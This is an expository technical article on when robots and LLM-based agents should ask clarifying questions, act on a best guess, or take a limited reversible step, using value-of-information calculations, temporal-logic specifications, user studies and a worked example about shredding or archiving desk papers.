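# When instruction-following robots and agents should ask and when they should guess

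## The choice between asking, acting and holding back

Instructions given to robots and software agents in ordinary language are often ambiguous. A person who tells a household robot to "get rid of the old papers on the desk" may want it to shred the papers or move them to an archive box. The robot can ask which, act on its best guess, or do something more limited while the meaning is unclear. Roboticists and interface designers have worked on this choice for decades, and developers of agents that run on large language models (LLMs) now face it too. Most of them weigh the trouble a wrong guess would cause the user against the trouble of answering a question.

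Requests can be unclear in several ways. *PARAssist* (2026), on a framework for service robots, lists doubts about which object the user means, about places and directions, and about the type of assistance the user wants. The instruction to get rid of the old papers raises at least two of these doubts. "Old" could cover last week's newspapers or only the bills from 2019, and "get rid of" could mean destroy or store. To keep the example simple, we will assume that every paper on the desk counts as old, so only the verb is in doubt. The instruction then has two interpretations, or things the user may have meant.

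### How a planner can carry out the wrong goal perfectly

Many robot planners do not work from sentences. They need a goal in a formal language, and a common one is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time, such as "always", "until" and "eventually", to ordinary true-or-false logic. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, give the usual definition: "eventually p" holds at a given moment if p is true at that moment or at some later one. With the letter F for "eventually", the two interpretations of the papers instruction become:

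- F(shredded): eventually the papers are shredded.
- F(in archive box): eventually the papers are in the archive box.

Each of these is a candidate specification, an interpretation written as a formal goal that a planner can carry out exactly. Formulas can also be nested. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" into a formula meaning that the robot eventually has picked up the red box and, from that point, eventually is in the storage area and puts the box down. The inner "eventually" fixes the order of the two steps.

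The operator F sets no deadline, so a robot that shreds the papers next month still satisfies F(shredded). It also puts no limit on what else happens. A robot that boxes the papers at noon and shreds them at one o'clock satisfies both formulas, even if the user wanted the papers kept. The archive interpretation implies that the robot never shreds the papers, and a careful translator adds this condition with the "always" operator. No plan can then satisfy both specifications.

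*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which covers translation into a related logic with explicit time bounds, distinguishes between what the user intends, the words they use, and the formula. If the words don't determine a single formula, the translator has to add an assumption, and the formula then contains something the user never said.

A planner cannot detect this, because it only receives a formula and searches for a sequence of actions that makes it true. Sundarsingh and colleagues point out that several LTL planners have correctness guarantees, but these cover only the step from formula to plan. If the translation is wrong, the planner "will faithfully optimize for the wrong task" (*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, 2026). *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, also warns that a program that checks plans against a wrong formula can report no violation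 for an unsafe plan, giving false assurance. In the papers case, the robot finds the papers, shreds them and meets its specification in full. If the user had wanted them archived, the error would lie entirely in the choice of formula.

### Keeping more than one interpretation

One remedy is to delay that choice. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, use the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The words "while avoiding A" could apply to the whole command or only to C, in which case a vehicle may drive through A on its way to B. Their translator keeps several grammatical analyses of the sentence, turns each into a formula, merges equivalent formulas, and gives each remaining one a plausibility score. It then rescales the scores to add up to one so that they serve as probabilities.

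Such a set of probabilities is a belief, the agent's estimate of how likely it is that the user meant each interpretation. A robot that has often seen its owner file papers might assign 0.7 to the archive box and 0.3 to the shredder.

Shah and colleagues observe that satisfying a belief over several formulas is much less clearly defined than satisfying one, and they offer four criteria. A robot can satisfy the most likely formula, satisfy as many formulas as possible, or weight each formula by its probability. It can also plan for a set of the most likely formulas, adding them until the remaining probability falls below a limit on risk. Sometimes one course of action serves the whole belief well. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a robot setting a dinner table has a fork, a bowl and a plate within reach and holds two formulas, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. It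 does best by placing the plate, then the bowl, and leaving the fork alone.

No such compromise is possible with the papers, because the two specifications conflict. Counting satisfied formulas gives a tie, and weighting them by probability favours the box. More important, all four criteria score a formula only as satisfied or not. Shredding papers that the owner needed therefore counts as one failure, the same as boxing papers that the owner wanted destroyed, although most owners would find the shredding far worse. The robot needs some measure of how bad each mistake would be, as well as a belief about what the owner wants.

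### The options

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out the basic choice between asking, acting and holding back. Its example was LookOut, a program that scanned incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate and on the expected benefits and drawbacks, LookOut waited, asked what the user wanted, or tried to fill in the appointment without asking.

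Recent work on LLM agents often limits the agent to two options. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent either clarify or commit at each turn, where committing ends the conversation with a final action. Its example is "book a flight to London", which omits the budget, the departure time and how many layovers the traveller will tolerate. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), acting does not have to end the exchange. The user may reply to an action with a correction, saying that the result is not what they meant, so the agent can learn the user's intent by acting as well as by asking.

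The simplest way to hold back is to do nothing, but a limited step that keeps both interpretations open is more useful where one exists. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the system is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting from an email, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, apply the same idea to a robot arm that helps a person eat. Before the system knows which bite of food the person wants, it turns the fork the right way and moves it towards all of them. This works only when the goals lie in roughly the same direction, because if the hand is directly between two goals, no movement helps with both.

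The layout of the house matters in the same way for the papers. If the shredder and the archive box are both in the hall, the robot can stack the papers and carry them there before choosing between them. If the shredder is in the basement and the box is in the attic, the first trip on the stairs already favours one interpretation. Unlike shredding, archiving also has the advantage of being reversible, since the robot can take the papers out of the box and shred them later.

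An agent may also be able to find the answer without asking the user. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, consider an agent that must cancel a flight reservation under a name that two reservations share. They recommend that the agent look up the answer when it can do so without changing anything, and ask the user when it can't. The household robot could read the label on the archive box or check the dates on the papers. Zhao and colleagues state the limit of looking as a theorem. If everything the agent may inspect would look the same in two situations, any agent, however cautious, will act as often in one as in the other until it asks. When nothing the robot can inspect shows what the user meant, it has to ask or guess.

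Before asking, the agent also has to work out which difference to ask about. In one procedure, which *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes, a language model translates the same requirement several times to produce candidate formulas. The system puts each formula back into plain language, compares the descriptions with one another and with the original, and writes a question about the points where they differ. For the papers, the question might be "Should I shred these, or put them in the archive box?" If the answer does not resolve the ambiguity, the system asks the user to restate the request.

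An agent can also take a middle course between asking and acting silently by acting and stating its assumption, so that the user can correct it. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, which recommended this for trivial doubts. The same passage advised more care where a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with a financial transaction.

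### What each option can cost

When a robot acts on the wrong interpretation, the user must notice the mistake, explain it and wait while the robot undoes what it can. Taking papers back out of a box, for example, takes a few minutes.

Asking also takes effort from the user, who has to stop what they are doing, understand what the robot needs and decide on an answer. If they are in a meeting, the task waits until they are free. Needless questions annoy people, and Horvitz listed bothering a user needlessly among the drawbacks a designer should consider. If the robot does nothing, the papers stay on the desk, and Horvitz noted that failing to provide a service the user wants does more harm as the user becomes more rushed. Even a limited step can be a nuisance if the owner had the papers in a particular order.

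Researchers measure the harm of a wrong action and the burden of a question on one scale. Utility is a number for how well an outcome serves the user, given what the user really meant. Boxing the papers has high utility if the user wanted them archived and lower utility if the user wanted them destroyed. Loss is the utility that the agent's action gives up compared with the best action for the user's true intent. Question cost is the time, effort and attention a question takes from the user, in the same units as the loss. Converting these into common units requires a judgment about the user. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, express it as an exchange rate, which is how much task success a user would give up to avoid one unit of demand on their attention. They treat the rate as unknown in advance because it differs from person to person. An agent can then ask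 when it expects the answer to reduce the loss by more than the question cost.

Zhao and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an agent may not act just because it is probably right. Each claim behind the act must meet one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled it by answering a question, or the agent discloses it while the user can still have the act undone. They cite a rule from agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, that an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it. If a robot is 95 percent sure its owner wants some papers shredded, and the papers look worthless, it might shred them after weighing the likely harm of a mistake against the burden of asking. The stricter standard would not allow that, but it would allow the robot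 to box the papers and tell the owner. The two approaches are closest when a mistake would do serious harm, because weighing harm against burden then favours asking too.

### Clarification, permission and physical help

A robot may talk to a person for reasons that have little to do with ambiguity. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) groups several of these under "asking for human assistance": getting details of a command, resolving a difficulty in the task, and finding out which course of action is safest. Studies of all these requests provide evidence about when machines should ask, so it helps to know what each request is for.

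An agent asks a clarifying question to find out what the user meant, and the answer changes its belief. It requests permission to find out whether it may do a particular thing, and the answer changes what it has authority to do. "May I shred these?" can do both. A yes also settles the interpretation, but a no might mean that the user wanted the papers put in the archive box or has had second thoughts about the whole job. Clarification doesn't always bring permission either. The user may well have meant "shred" even if half the papers belong to someone else in the house.

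Software research often mixes clarifying questions with requests for confirmation. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a guard, a small model that labels each action an LLM agent proposes as one to execute, ask the user about or refuse. The "ask" label covers acceptable actions whose purpose or target is unclear, and some user profiles also require confirmation before any irreversible action. Zhang and colleagues count clarifications, optional confirmations and requests to respond to a suggestion as interruptions, but exclude confirmations and identity checks that the service's rules require. Counts of questions from either source therefore include more than clarifying questions.

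Requests for physical help differ more. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) uses CoBot, a wheeled robot that carries objects around an office building. CoBot has a set destination floor, but it has no arms and needs a person to press the lift button. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues), a robot that has run into a failure asks, "Please give me the white table leg that is on the black table." Neither robot is uncertain about its goal, and a better guess would not get the button pressed. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) likewise describes such requests as a response to a task the robot cannot complete alone.

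The person who helps is also often someone other than the person who gave the instruction. CoBot may wait at the lift for whoever comes by, or go and interrupt somebody in an office, and Rosenthal and Veloso weigh that interruption against the time the robot would lose by waiting. The household robot faces the same trade-off when it considers calling its owner out of a meeting to ask about the papers. Studies of physical help can therefore help estimate how willing people are to be interrupted, and how often, but they do not measure how much a clarifying answer would improve the robot's choice between the shredder and the box.

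## Comparing the loss from a wrong guess with the price of a question

A robot deciding whether to shred or archive a document can calculate how much its owner's answer would improve the choice, and whether that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The calculation uses the probability of each thing the owner might have meant and the loss from each possible mistake. The method comes from mid-twentieth-century statistics, and Horvitz applied the same kind of reasoning to user interfaces in 1999 with LookOut, a program that helped users schedule meetings from their email.

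### Thresholds for acting, asking and waiting

Horvitz started with two options, acting and doing nothing. The user either has a certain goal or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes, each with a utility between 0 and 1. The utilities below are invented, but they suit a program like LookOut.

| | User wants to schedule a meeting | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Program fills in an appointment | 1 | 0 |
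| Program does nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

Doing nothing for a user who wanted a meeting still scores 0.5, because the user can open the calendar by hand. Let p be the probability that the user wants to schedule. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- Doing nothing: p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.5p

The two are equal when p is 2/3. Horvitz called this value p*. The program should act when p is above p* and leave the user alone when p is below it. In general, p* = H / (H + M), where H is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it and M is the harm of not acting when the user does. Here H is 1 and M is 0.5.

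The threshold p* depends on the situation. For a user in a hurry, the 0.5 in the table might fall to 0.25, which lowers p* to about 0.57. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window does more harm and p* rises. Horvitz noted that a bigger screen lowers p*, because the window covers less of what the user is looking at.

Asking adds a third option with two more outcomes. Suppose a question has a utility of 0.9 whether or not the user wants a meeting, because it takes a moment's attention and then leads to the right result. Doing nothing is now best when p is below 0.2, asking is best between 0.2 and 0.9, and acting is best above 0.9. The old threshold of 2/3 falls inside the asking range, the range of probabilities in which asking is better than every other option. If the user is so busy that a question has a utility of only 0.6, there is no asking range, because at every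 value of p either acting or doing nothing has an expected utility of at least 2/3.

LookOut estimated p with a text classifier, a program that learns to sort messages by the words in them. Its developers trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not, and it kept learning from what the user did with later messages. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud and, if the user was too busy to respond, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited for a response depended on p. Users could enter their own utilities, from which LookOut recalculated the thresholds, or set the two thresholds directly. The 1999 paper includes data on how long users read a message before they want help with it, but it doesn't compare users' results with and without the thresholds. It therefore shows that the scheme is workable, but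 not how much it helps.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of options. If each option's expected utility is a straight line in p, the best option at any value of p is the one with the highest line, and the best option changes only where two lines cross. The paper also shows that a fixed threshold on p alone treats two suggestions the same if they are equally likely to be wanted, even when one is much riskier to carry out.

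### What an answer is worth

Horvitz's utility for asking combines the nuisance of the question with the benefit of whatever the system does after hearing the answer. To separate the two, Dong and colleagues and other designers of recent agents use the value of information, which they trace to Howard (1966) and to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961. The agent calculates it in four steps:

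1. Find the best action under the current belief, and its expected utility.
2. For each answer the user might give, update the belief and find the best action again.
3. Average the expected utilities from step 2, weighting each by the probability of that answer.
4. Subtract the result of step 1.

In symbols, with q for the question, y for an answer and a for an action:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

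The sum runs over the possible answers, and each "max" picks the best action. The agent should ask if the result is larger than the question cost. If several questions pass this test, it should ask the one with the largest surplus.

This comparison measures the worth of an answer as the expected gain in utility. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes an alternative measure, the most one should pay for the information. When attitudes to risk matter, it advises against using the expected-utility measure for some comparisons between decisions. Both measures give the same number if losses and question costs are in the same units and the user is neutral about risk, as in the papers example below.

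An agent's expected regret is the expected loss from acting now instead of with full knowledge of the user's intent. It equals the value of information of an answer that removes all doubt about that intent, so no question about the intent can be worth more. If the expected regret is less than the loss from asking a question, the agent can act without considering any questions.

The value of information can't be negative if the answer is free and the agent interprets it correctly. Suppose the robot would archive the papers if it had to choose now. Whatever the owner says, the robot can still archive them, and it will switch to shredding only if the answer makes shredding look better. So for every possible answer, the best action is worth at least as much as archiving. Averaged over all the answers, archiving is worth what it was before the question, because the updated probabilities average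 out to the original ones. The robot therefore expects to do at least as well with the answer as without it, and better only if some possible answer would change what it does.

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version of this proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier forms of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the argument to uncertain evidence, such as a reply that the robot only partly hears.

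The result depends on the agent having exact probabilities. A robot might know only that the chance of "shred" is between 0.6 and 0.95. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with such imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible decision theories available for them. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) also find that the value of information may be negative for some attitudes to ambiguity. Most work on clarifying questions avoids the problem by giving each interpretation a single probability.

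### The desk papers in numbers

Suppose that shredding papers the owner wanted to keep causes a loss of 100. Archiving papers the owner wanted destroyed is reversible and causes a loss of only 5. A question costs 1, and for now the owner always answers correctly. If p is the probability that the owner meant "shred", the expected losses are:

- Shredding: 100 × (1 − p)
- Archiving: 5 × p
- Asking first: 1

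| Chance of "shred" | Shred | Archive | Ask | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Archive |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 3 | 4.85 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Shred |

When the chance that the owner meant "shred" is 0.9, asking avoids an expected loss of 4.5 and adds a loss of 1, so the robot should ask. If it can't ask, it should archive the papers, even though the owner is nine times as likely to have meant "shred", because a 10% chance of losing 100 is worse than a 90% chance of losing 5. Archiving remains the better guess until the chance of "shred" passes about 0.952.

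Asking beats archiving when 5p is more than 1, so when p is above 0.2. It beats shredding when 100(1 − p) is more than 1, so when p is below 0.99. The robot should therefore ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.99. Each end of this range depends on the loss from a different mistake. If the papers become twice as valuable to the owner, so that wrongly shredding them loses 200, the upper end moves to 0.995 and the lower end stays at 0.2. Raising the price of a question moves both ends inwards until they meet at a price of about 4.76, above which the robot should never ask.

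The robot that had often seen its owner file papers gave "shred" a probability of only 0.3. It should also ask, because archiving without asking has an expected loss of 1.5, slightly more than the loss from asking.

### Wrong answers and no answer

Owners sometimes mishear a question or answer without thinking. Suppose that the answer is wrong 5 percent of the time, whichever of the two the owner meant. At a 0.9 chance of "shred", there are two ways for the exchange to go wrong:

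- The owner meant "shred" but says "archive": 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.225
- The owner meant "archive" but says "shred": 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5

The total expected loss from asking, including the loss from the question itself, is about 1.73, well below the 4.5 expected from archiving. Asking remains better until about 24 percent of answers are wrong.

With 5 percent errors, though, the asking range shrinks a good deal, to between about 0.62 and 0.987, with nearly all of the change at the lower end. At a probability of 0.3, the robot should now archive the papers without asking. Even if the owner answered "shred", there would be about an 11 percent chance that the answer was a mistake, which is too high when wrongly shredding the papers loses 100. The robot would therefore archive them whatever the owner said.

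A robot that ignores the chance that an answer is wrong can do worse by asking, even when the question is free. Suppose 40 percent of answers are wrong and the robot follows all of them. Its expected loss at 0.9 is then 5.8, compared with 4.5 for archiving at once. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent weighs each answer by its reliability. With answers this unreliable, the robot should archive whatever the answer is.

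Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the owner doesn't respond, and that silence gives no clue to what was meant. Without a reply, the robot has incurred the question cost for nothing and falls back on archiving. At 0.9, the expected loss of asking is 1 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 2.8, so the robot should still ask. It should stop asking only if more than about 78 percent of its questions go unanswered. These figures assume that the question cost of 1 includes any harm from waiting, which may not be true if someone needs the desk.

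### Questions that change nothing

Many agents use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence in the most likely interpretation falls below a fixed threshold. No single threshold works for both a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of "shred", because the robot should ask only in the first case but its confidence is 0.9 in both. With a threshold of 0.85, it never asks, so when "shred" is the likelier meaning it shreds the papers at an expected loss of 10. Raising the threshold to 0.95 makes it ask in both cases, and when "archive" is the likelier meaning it accepts a loss of 1 from asking to avoid an expected loss of 0.5.

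A threshold can also make an agent ask about things that don't matter. Suppose the robot is also unsure why the owner wants the desk cleared. It is equally likely to be for a new monitor or for a visitor, and the reason makes no difference to where the papers should go. The most likely of the four resulting interpretations, "shred, for the monitor", has a probability of at most 0.45. If the robot asks about the verb and hears "shred", its confidence in that interpretation rises only to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, it then asks the owner about the reason as well.

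Choosing questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer, leads to the same mistake. Researchers often measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The question about the reason would yield a full bit, while the question about the verb, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, would yield only about 0.47 bits. An agent that picks the question with the higher information gain asks about the reason first, although that answer has a value of zero and the answer about the verb has a value of 4.5.

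A designer could avoid this by treating two interpretations as different only if they call for different actions. This helps, but the designer then has to work out what the agent would do under each interpretation, which is a large part of calculating the value of information. It also leaves out the size of the losses. Information gain on the verb alone is highest when the two meanings are equally likely, but the answer is then worth only 2.5. The answer is worth most, 4.76, when one meaning has a probability of about 0.952, even though the information gain there is only 0.28 bits.

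In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley wrote that information gain suits experiments whose goal is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world" (quoted in *Active Inference with People*, 2026). *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) compared experiments planned around the later decision with experiments planned without regard to it. In tests on clinical trials, consumer persuasion, image acquisition, and ranking and selection, the experiments planned around the decision often did substantially better and collected different data.

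Both simpler rules can still be useful, because what an agent is most unsure about often matters. The system in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) raised the average success rate by 3.7 percent over its baselines, with an average of 0.3 extra steps. Its developers say that an agent still has to check whether the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three uncertainty thresholds with five language models on a shopping benchmark and a household-task benchmark. It scored the thresholds by F1, which penalises both missed and needless questions.

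| Threshold on uncertainty | Shopping, average F1 | Household tasks, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.464 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.291 | 0.50 |

No threshold was best for every combination of model and benchmark. The two lower thresholds scored similarly on average, so a designer may not need to tune the threshold very finely. But F1 weights every missed question equally, so it can't show whether a threshold fails in the cases where a mistake is serious.

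There are sometimes social reasons to ask. Tang and colleagues agree that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's belief, what the agent is permitted to do, or the value of its later actions. But they add that a question can be polite or help a relationship. For example, a person who asks why you are clearing your desk may only be making conversation. If a designer wants a robot to ask such questions, their social benefit belongs in the calculation as a separate item.

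### Whether people weigh uncertainty and cost together

If people decide whether to ask by the same rule, their uncertainty should affect the decision more when not asking could lead to a larger loss. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction in two experiments.

In the first, 125 participants read short scenes such as one in which a customer walks into a bar and asks what drinks there are. The bar had either two or four each of cocktails and soft drinks. In some scenes the customer was equally likely to want either kind, and in others almost certainly wanted one kind in particular. Participants chose whether to ask what the customer wanted, list all the drinks, list only the cocktails, or list only the soft drinks. Each participant saw all four combinations of uncertainty and list length.

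With eight drinks to list, participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted (estimated effect 1.58 in log-odds, 95 percent credible interval 0.75 to 2.48). With only four drinks, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking (−0.21, interval −0.99 to 0.58), and participants who were unsure listed all four instead. Listing every drink takes effort but is safe because it works whatever the customer wants. The result therefore doesn't show how people decide whether to ask when a wrong guess could be a serious mistake.

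The second experiment directly varied how much harm a mistake would do. The analysis covered 118 of 120 participants, who rated how likely people would be to respond in various ways to an instruction. In one scene, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, where opening the wrong one does little harm. In a high-stakes scene, the mistake is breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Other scenes left it unclear how to do something or by when.

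Ratings for asking were 19.9 points out of 100 higher with some uncertainty than with none. Raising uncertainty from low to high, for example from two cabinets to three, had no measurable further effect (0.03 points, interval −4.99 to 5.23). Ratings for acting directly fell at both steps, by 25.9 points and then by another 7.9. When a mistake had worse consequences, ratings for asking rose by 4.5 points and ratings for acting fell by 6.6.

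Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret the flat response to further uncertainty as a threshold, where any doubt is enough to make people consider asking. People could also show this pattern if they were weighing the value of information. A person who guesses between two cabinets is wrong half the time, and a person who guesses among three is wrong two-thirds of the time. If the loss from asking is less than half the loss from a mistake, asking is better than guessing in both situations.

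The second experiment gives weaker support for the idea that uncertainty and the loss from a mistake act together. Going from no uncertainty to low uncertainty raised asking by 21.2 points when the loss was large and by 18.6 points when it was small, a difference well within the margin of error of either figure. Each factor had an effect, but these results don't show that one strengthens the other. The clearest evidence of that interaction comes from the bar.

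To explain the results from the bar, the researchers built a model around expected regret:

Expected regret = Σ P(g) × [best utility available if the goal is g − utility of the chosen action if the goal is g]

The sum runs over the customer's possible goals, and the chosen action is the best one available without asking. Listing the right kind of drink has a utility of 1 and listing the wrong kind has a utility of 0. Listing everything has a utility of 1 − δ, where δ is the effort of the longer answer. If ε is the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind, a short answer has an expected regret of ε and a full list has a regret of δ. The person answering can choose whichever is smaller. The model then turns this number into a probability of asking:

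P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

Here c is the regret at which people ask half the time, and τ sets how sharply their behaviour changes around that point. Fitting the model to the data gave average estimates of 0.18 for c and 3.60 for τ. Putting the average estimates for all the quantities into the formula gives roughly the following.

| Scene | ε | δ | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
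|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks, unsure | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight drinks, fairly sure | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four drinks, unsure | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four drinks, fairly sure | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

With four drinks, listing everything takes so little effort that uncertainty about the customer no longer affects the calculation. This matches what participants did. The model predicted the data better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the effort. It did not account for a tendency to choose whichever kind of drink the scene mentioned last, and it passed a check against the rate of questions alone but failed one against the whole pattern of replies. The formula describes how people tend to behave, and with these estimates it gives about a one-in-three chance of asking even when the expected regret is zero. A robot that copied it would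 therefore ask some pointless questions.

The researchers fitted the model only to the first experiment. They did not vary the cost of asking in either experiment, so c may reflect the effort of asking a question, the fear of looking incompetent, or something else.

Language models can be much less sensitive to the penalty for asking. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earned one point, and a model could consult an expert but lost points for waiting. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct answer from the expert left a model with a lower score than a wrong answer of its own. The models still consulted the expert between 20.8 and 94.1 percent of the time, depending on the model.

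In a separate task with eight models, You and colleagues used a simple external rule to compare the expected scores and choose between the model's answer and the expert's. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. Consulting an expert on facts is different from asking a user what they meant, but the result is a reason to do the comparison outside the model. The rule did about as well with each model's average accuracy as with the model's confidence on each question, so a rough probability was enough as long as the rule made the comparison.

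### When nobody knows the numbers

One objection is that a household robot doesn't have these numbers. No owner has told it that losing the papers would be 100 times as bad as answering a question. Tsvilodub and colleagues raise a similar problem about people: there is no obvious common scale for comparing a long-winded answer with a broken door. If the utilities are guesses, the calculation may seem more precise than it is.

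Sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the decision changes, answers part of the objection. Only the ratios between the numbers matter, since multiplying them all by ten leaves every choice the same. At a 0.9 chance of "shred", with a reliable owner and the other numbers held fixed, the robot should ask as long as:

- the question cost is below 4.5;
- the loss from wrong shredding is above 10;
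- the loss from wrong archiving is above about 1.1.

The loss from shredding the wrong papers could be 20 or 20,000, and the robot should ask in either case. An owner doesn't need to know the papers' exact value to agree that losing them would be at least ten times as bad as answering a question.

Changing one number at a time can miss combinations that matter. A question cost of 3 and an archiving loss of 3 are each within these limits, but together they make archiving the better choice, with an expected loss of 2.7. A designer should also test plausible values in combination, including different rates of wrong answers. A small change in that rate can move the lower end of the asking range a long way, as in the example with a 5 percent error rate.

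If the robot is unsure how large a loss would be, it can often use the average. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the papers are junk mail and old receipts, with a loss of 10 if the robot shreds them by mistake, and a 10 percent chance that they include the deeds to the house, with a loss of 910. The average loss is 100, so the decision is the same as before. This works if the value of the papers is unrelated to what the owner meant and the robot can't learn more about that value. If it can look through the pile first, it should consider doing so, because finding the deeds would change its choice.

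Near the edge of the asking range, small errors in the numbers can change the decision, but the wrong choice usually adds little to the expected loss. At a 0.3 chance of "shred", asking has an expected loss of 1 and archiving 1.5, so wrongly archiving adds only 0.5. Underestimating a large loss is more dangerous. At a 0.995 chance of "shred", the robot calculates an expected loss of 0.5 from shredding and goes ahead. If the papers are worth 10,000 to the owner, the true expected loss is 50, and the robot should have asked.

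Owners can supply some of the missing numbers indirectly. Horvitz pointed out that setting a threshold by hand implies a set of utilities. If an owner tells the robot to archive without asking below 0.2 and to shred without asking above 0.99, those thresholds imply that a wrong archiving is 5 times as bad as a question and a wrong shredding 100 times as bad. The robot can state these ratios in plain words, and an owner who finds them absurd can change the thresholds.

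Another way to estimate the loss from a mistake is to compare it with other mistakes. *UtilityBench* (2026) does this for 15,000 questions put to language models. Judges, which are also language models, look at four questions at a time and pick the ones where a wrong response would have the most and the least serious consequences. A statistical model then converts these choices into an estimated loss for each question. Because the estimates depend on the language models' judgments, they may not match how serious a mistake is to the person who bears the loss. The comparisons also rank mistakes only against one another. A robot could use them to determine that shredding the deeds is far worse than boxing the junk mail, but not how either compares with interrupting the owner in a meeting.

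## Robots that plan questions and physical actions together

Suppose a user asks a robot for "the cup" in a kitchen with four cups: one red and one blue on the table, and one red and one blue on the counter. Each is equally likely to be the right one, bringing the wrong cup causes a loss of 10, and each yes-or-no question causes a loss of 3. Guessing has an expected loss of 7.5. If the robot asks "Is it red?" and then guesses between the two remaining cups, the expected loss is 3 + 5 = 8. A robot that only compares guessing immediately with asking one question first will therefore guess. But a second question, "Is it on the table?", would identify the cup, so asking both questions has a total loss of only 6.

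The robot can also get information by looking at the counter, moving closer to see better, or pointing at a cup and asking "this one?" Each of these takes time and affects which questions are still worth asking. For example, if the robot looks at the counter and sees that both cups there are cracked, one question is enough. To choose well, the robot has to compare sequences of questions and movements.

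### The POMDP

Many roboticists make this comparison with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential choice in which part of the state is hidden. For a robot that fetches things, it has five parts:

- **States.** The hidden part is what the user wants. The rest, such as the robot's own position, may be visible.
- **Actions.** The robot can move, look, pick something up or ask a question.
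- **Transitions.** These are the probabilities that an action changes the state. Moving changes the robot's position, but a question normally leaves the user's intent as it was.
- **Observations.** The robot receives camera images, spoken words, pointing gestures and answers. The model gives the probability of each observation in each state.
- **Rewards.** The right object earns a positive reward and the wrong one a negative reward. Each question or movement has a small charge.

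The robot updates its belief b after every action a and observation o. If the user's intent stays the same, the new belief in each state s is:

b′(s) ∝ P(o | s, a) × b(s)

The symbol ∝ means that the robot rescales the results to add up to one. The value of a belief is the expected total reward from making the best choices from then on:

V(b) = max [ R(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′) ]

The "max" picks the best action, R is its expected immediate reward, and the sum runs over the observations that might follow. Because V also appears on the right-hand side, the value of a question includes the value of any later questions. Replacing that second V with the value of the best immediate guess gives the one-step value of information, which fails in the cups example.

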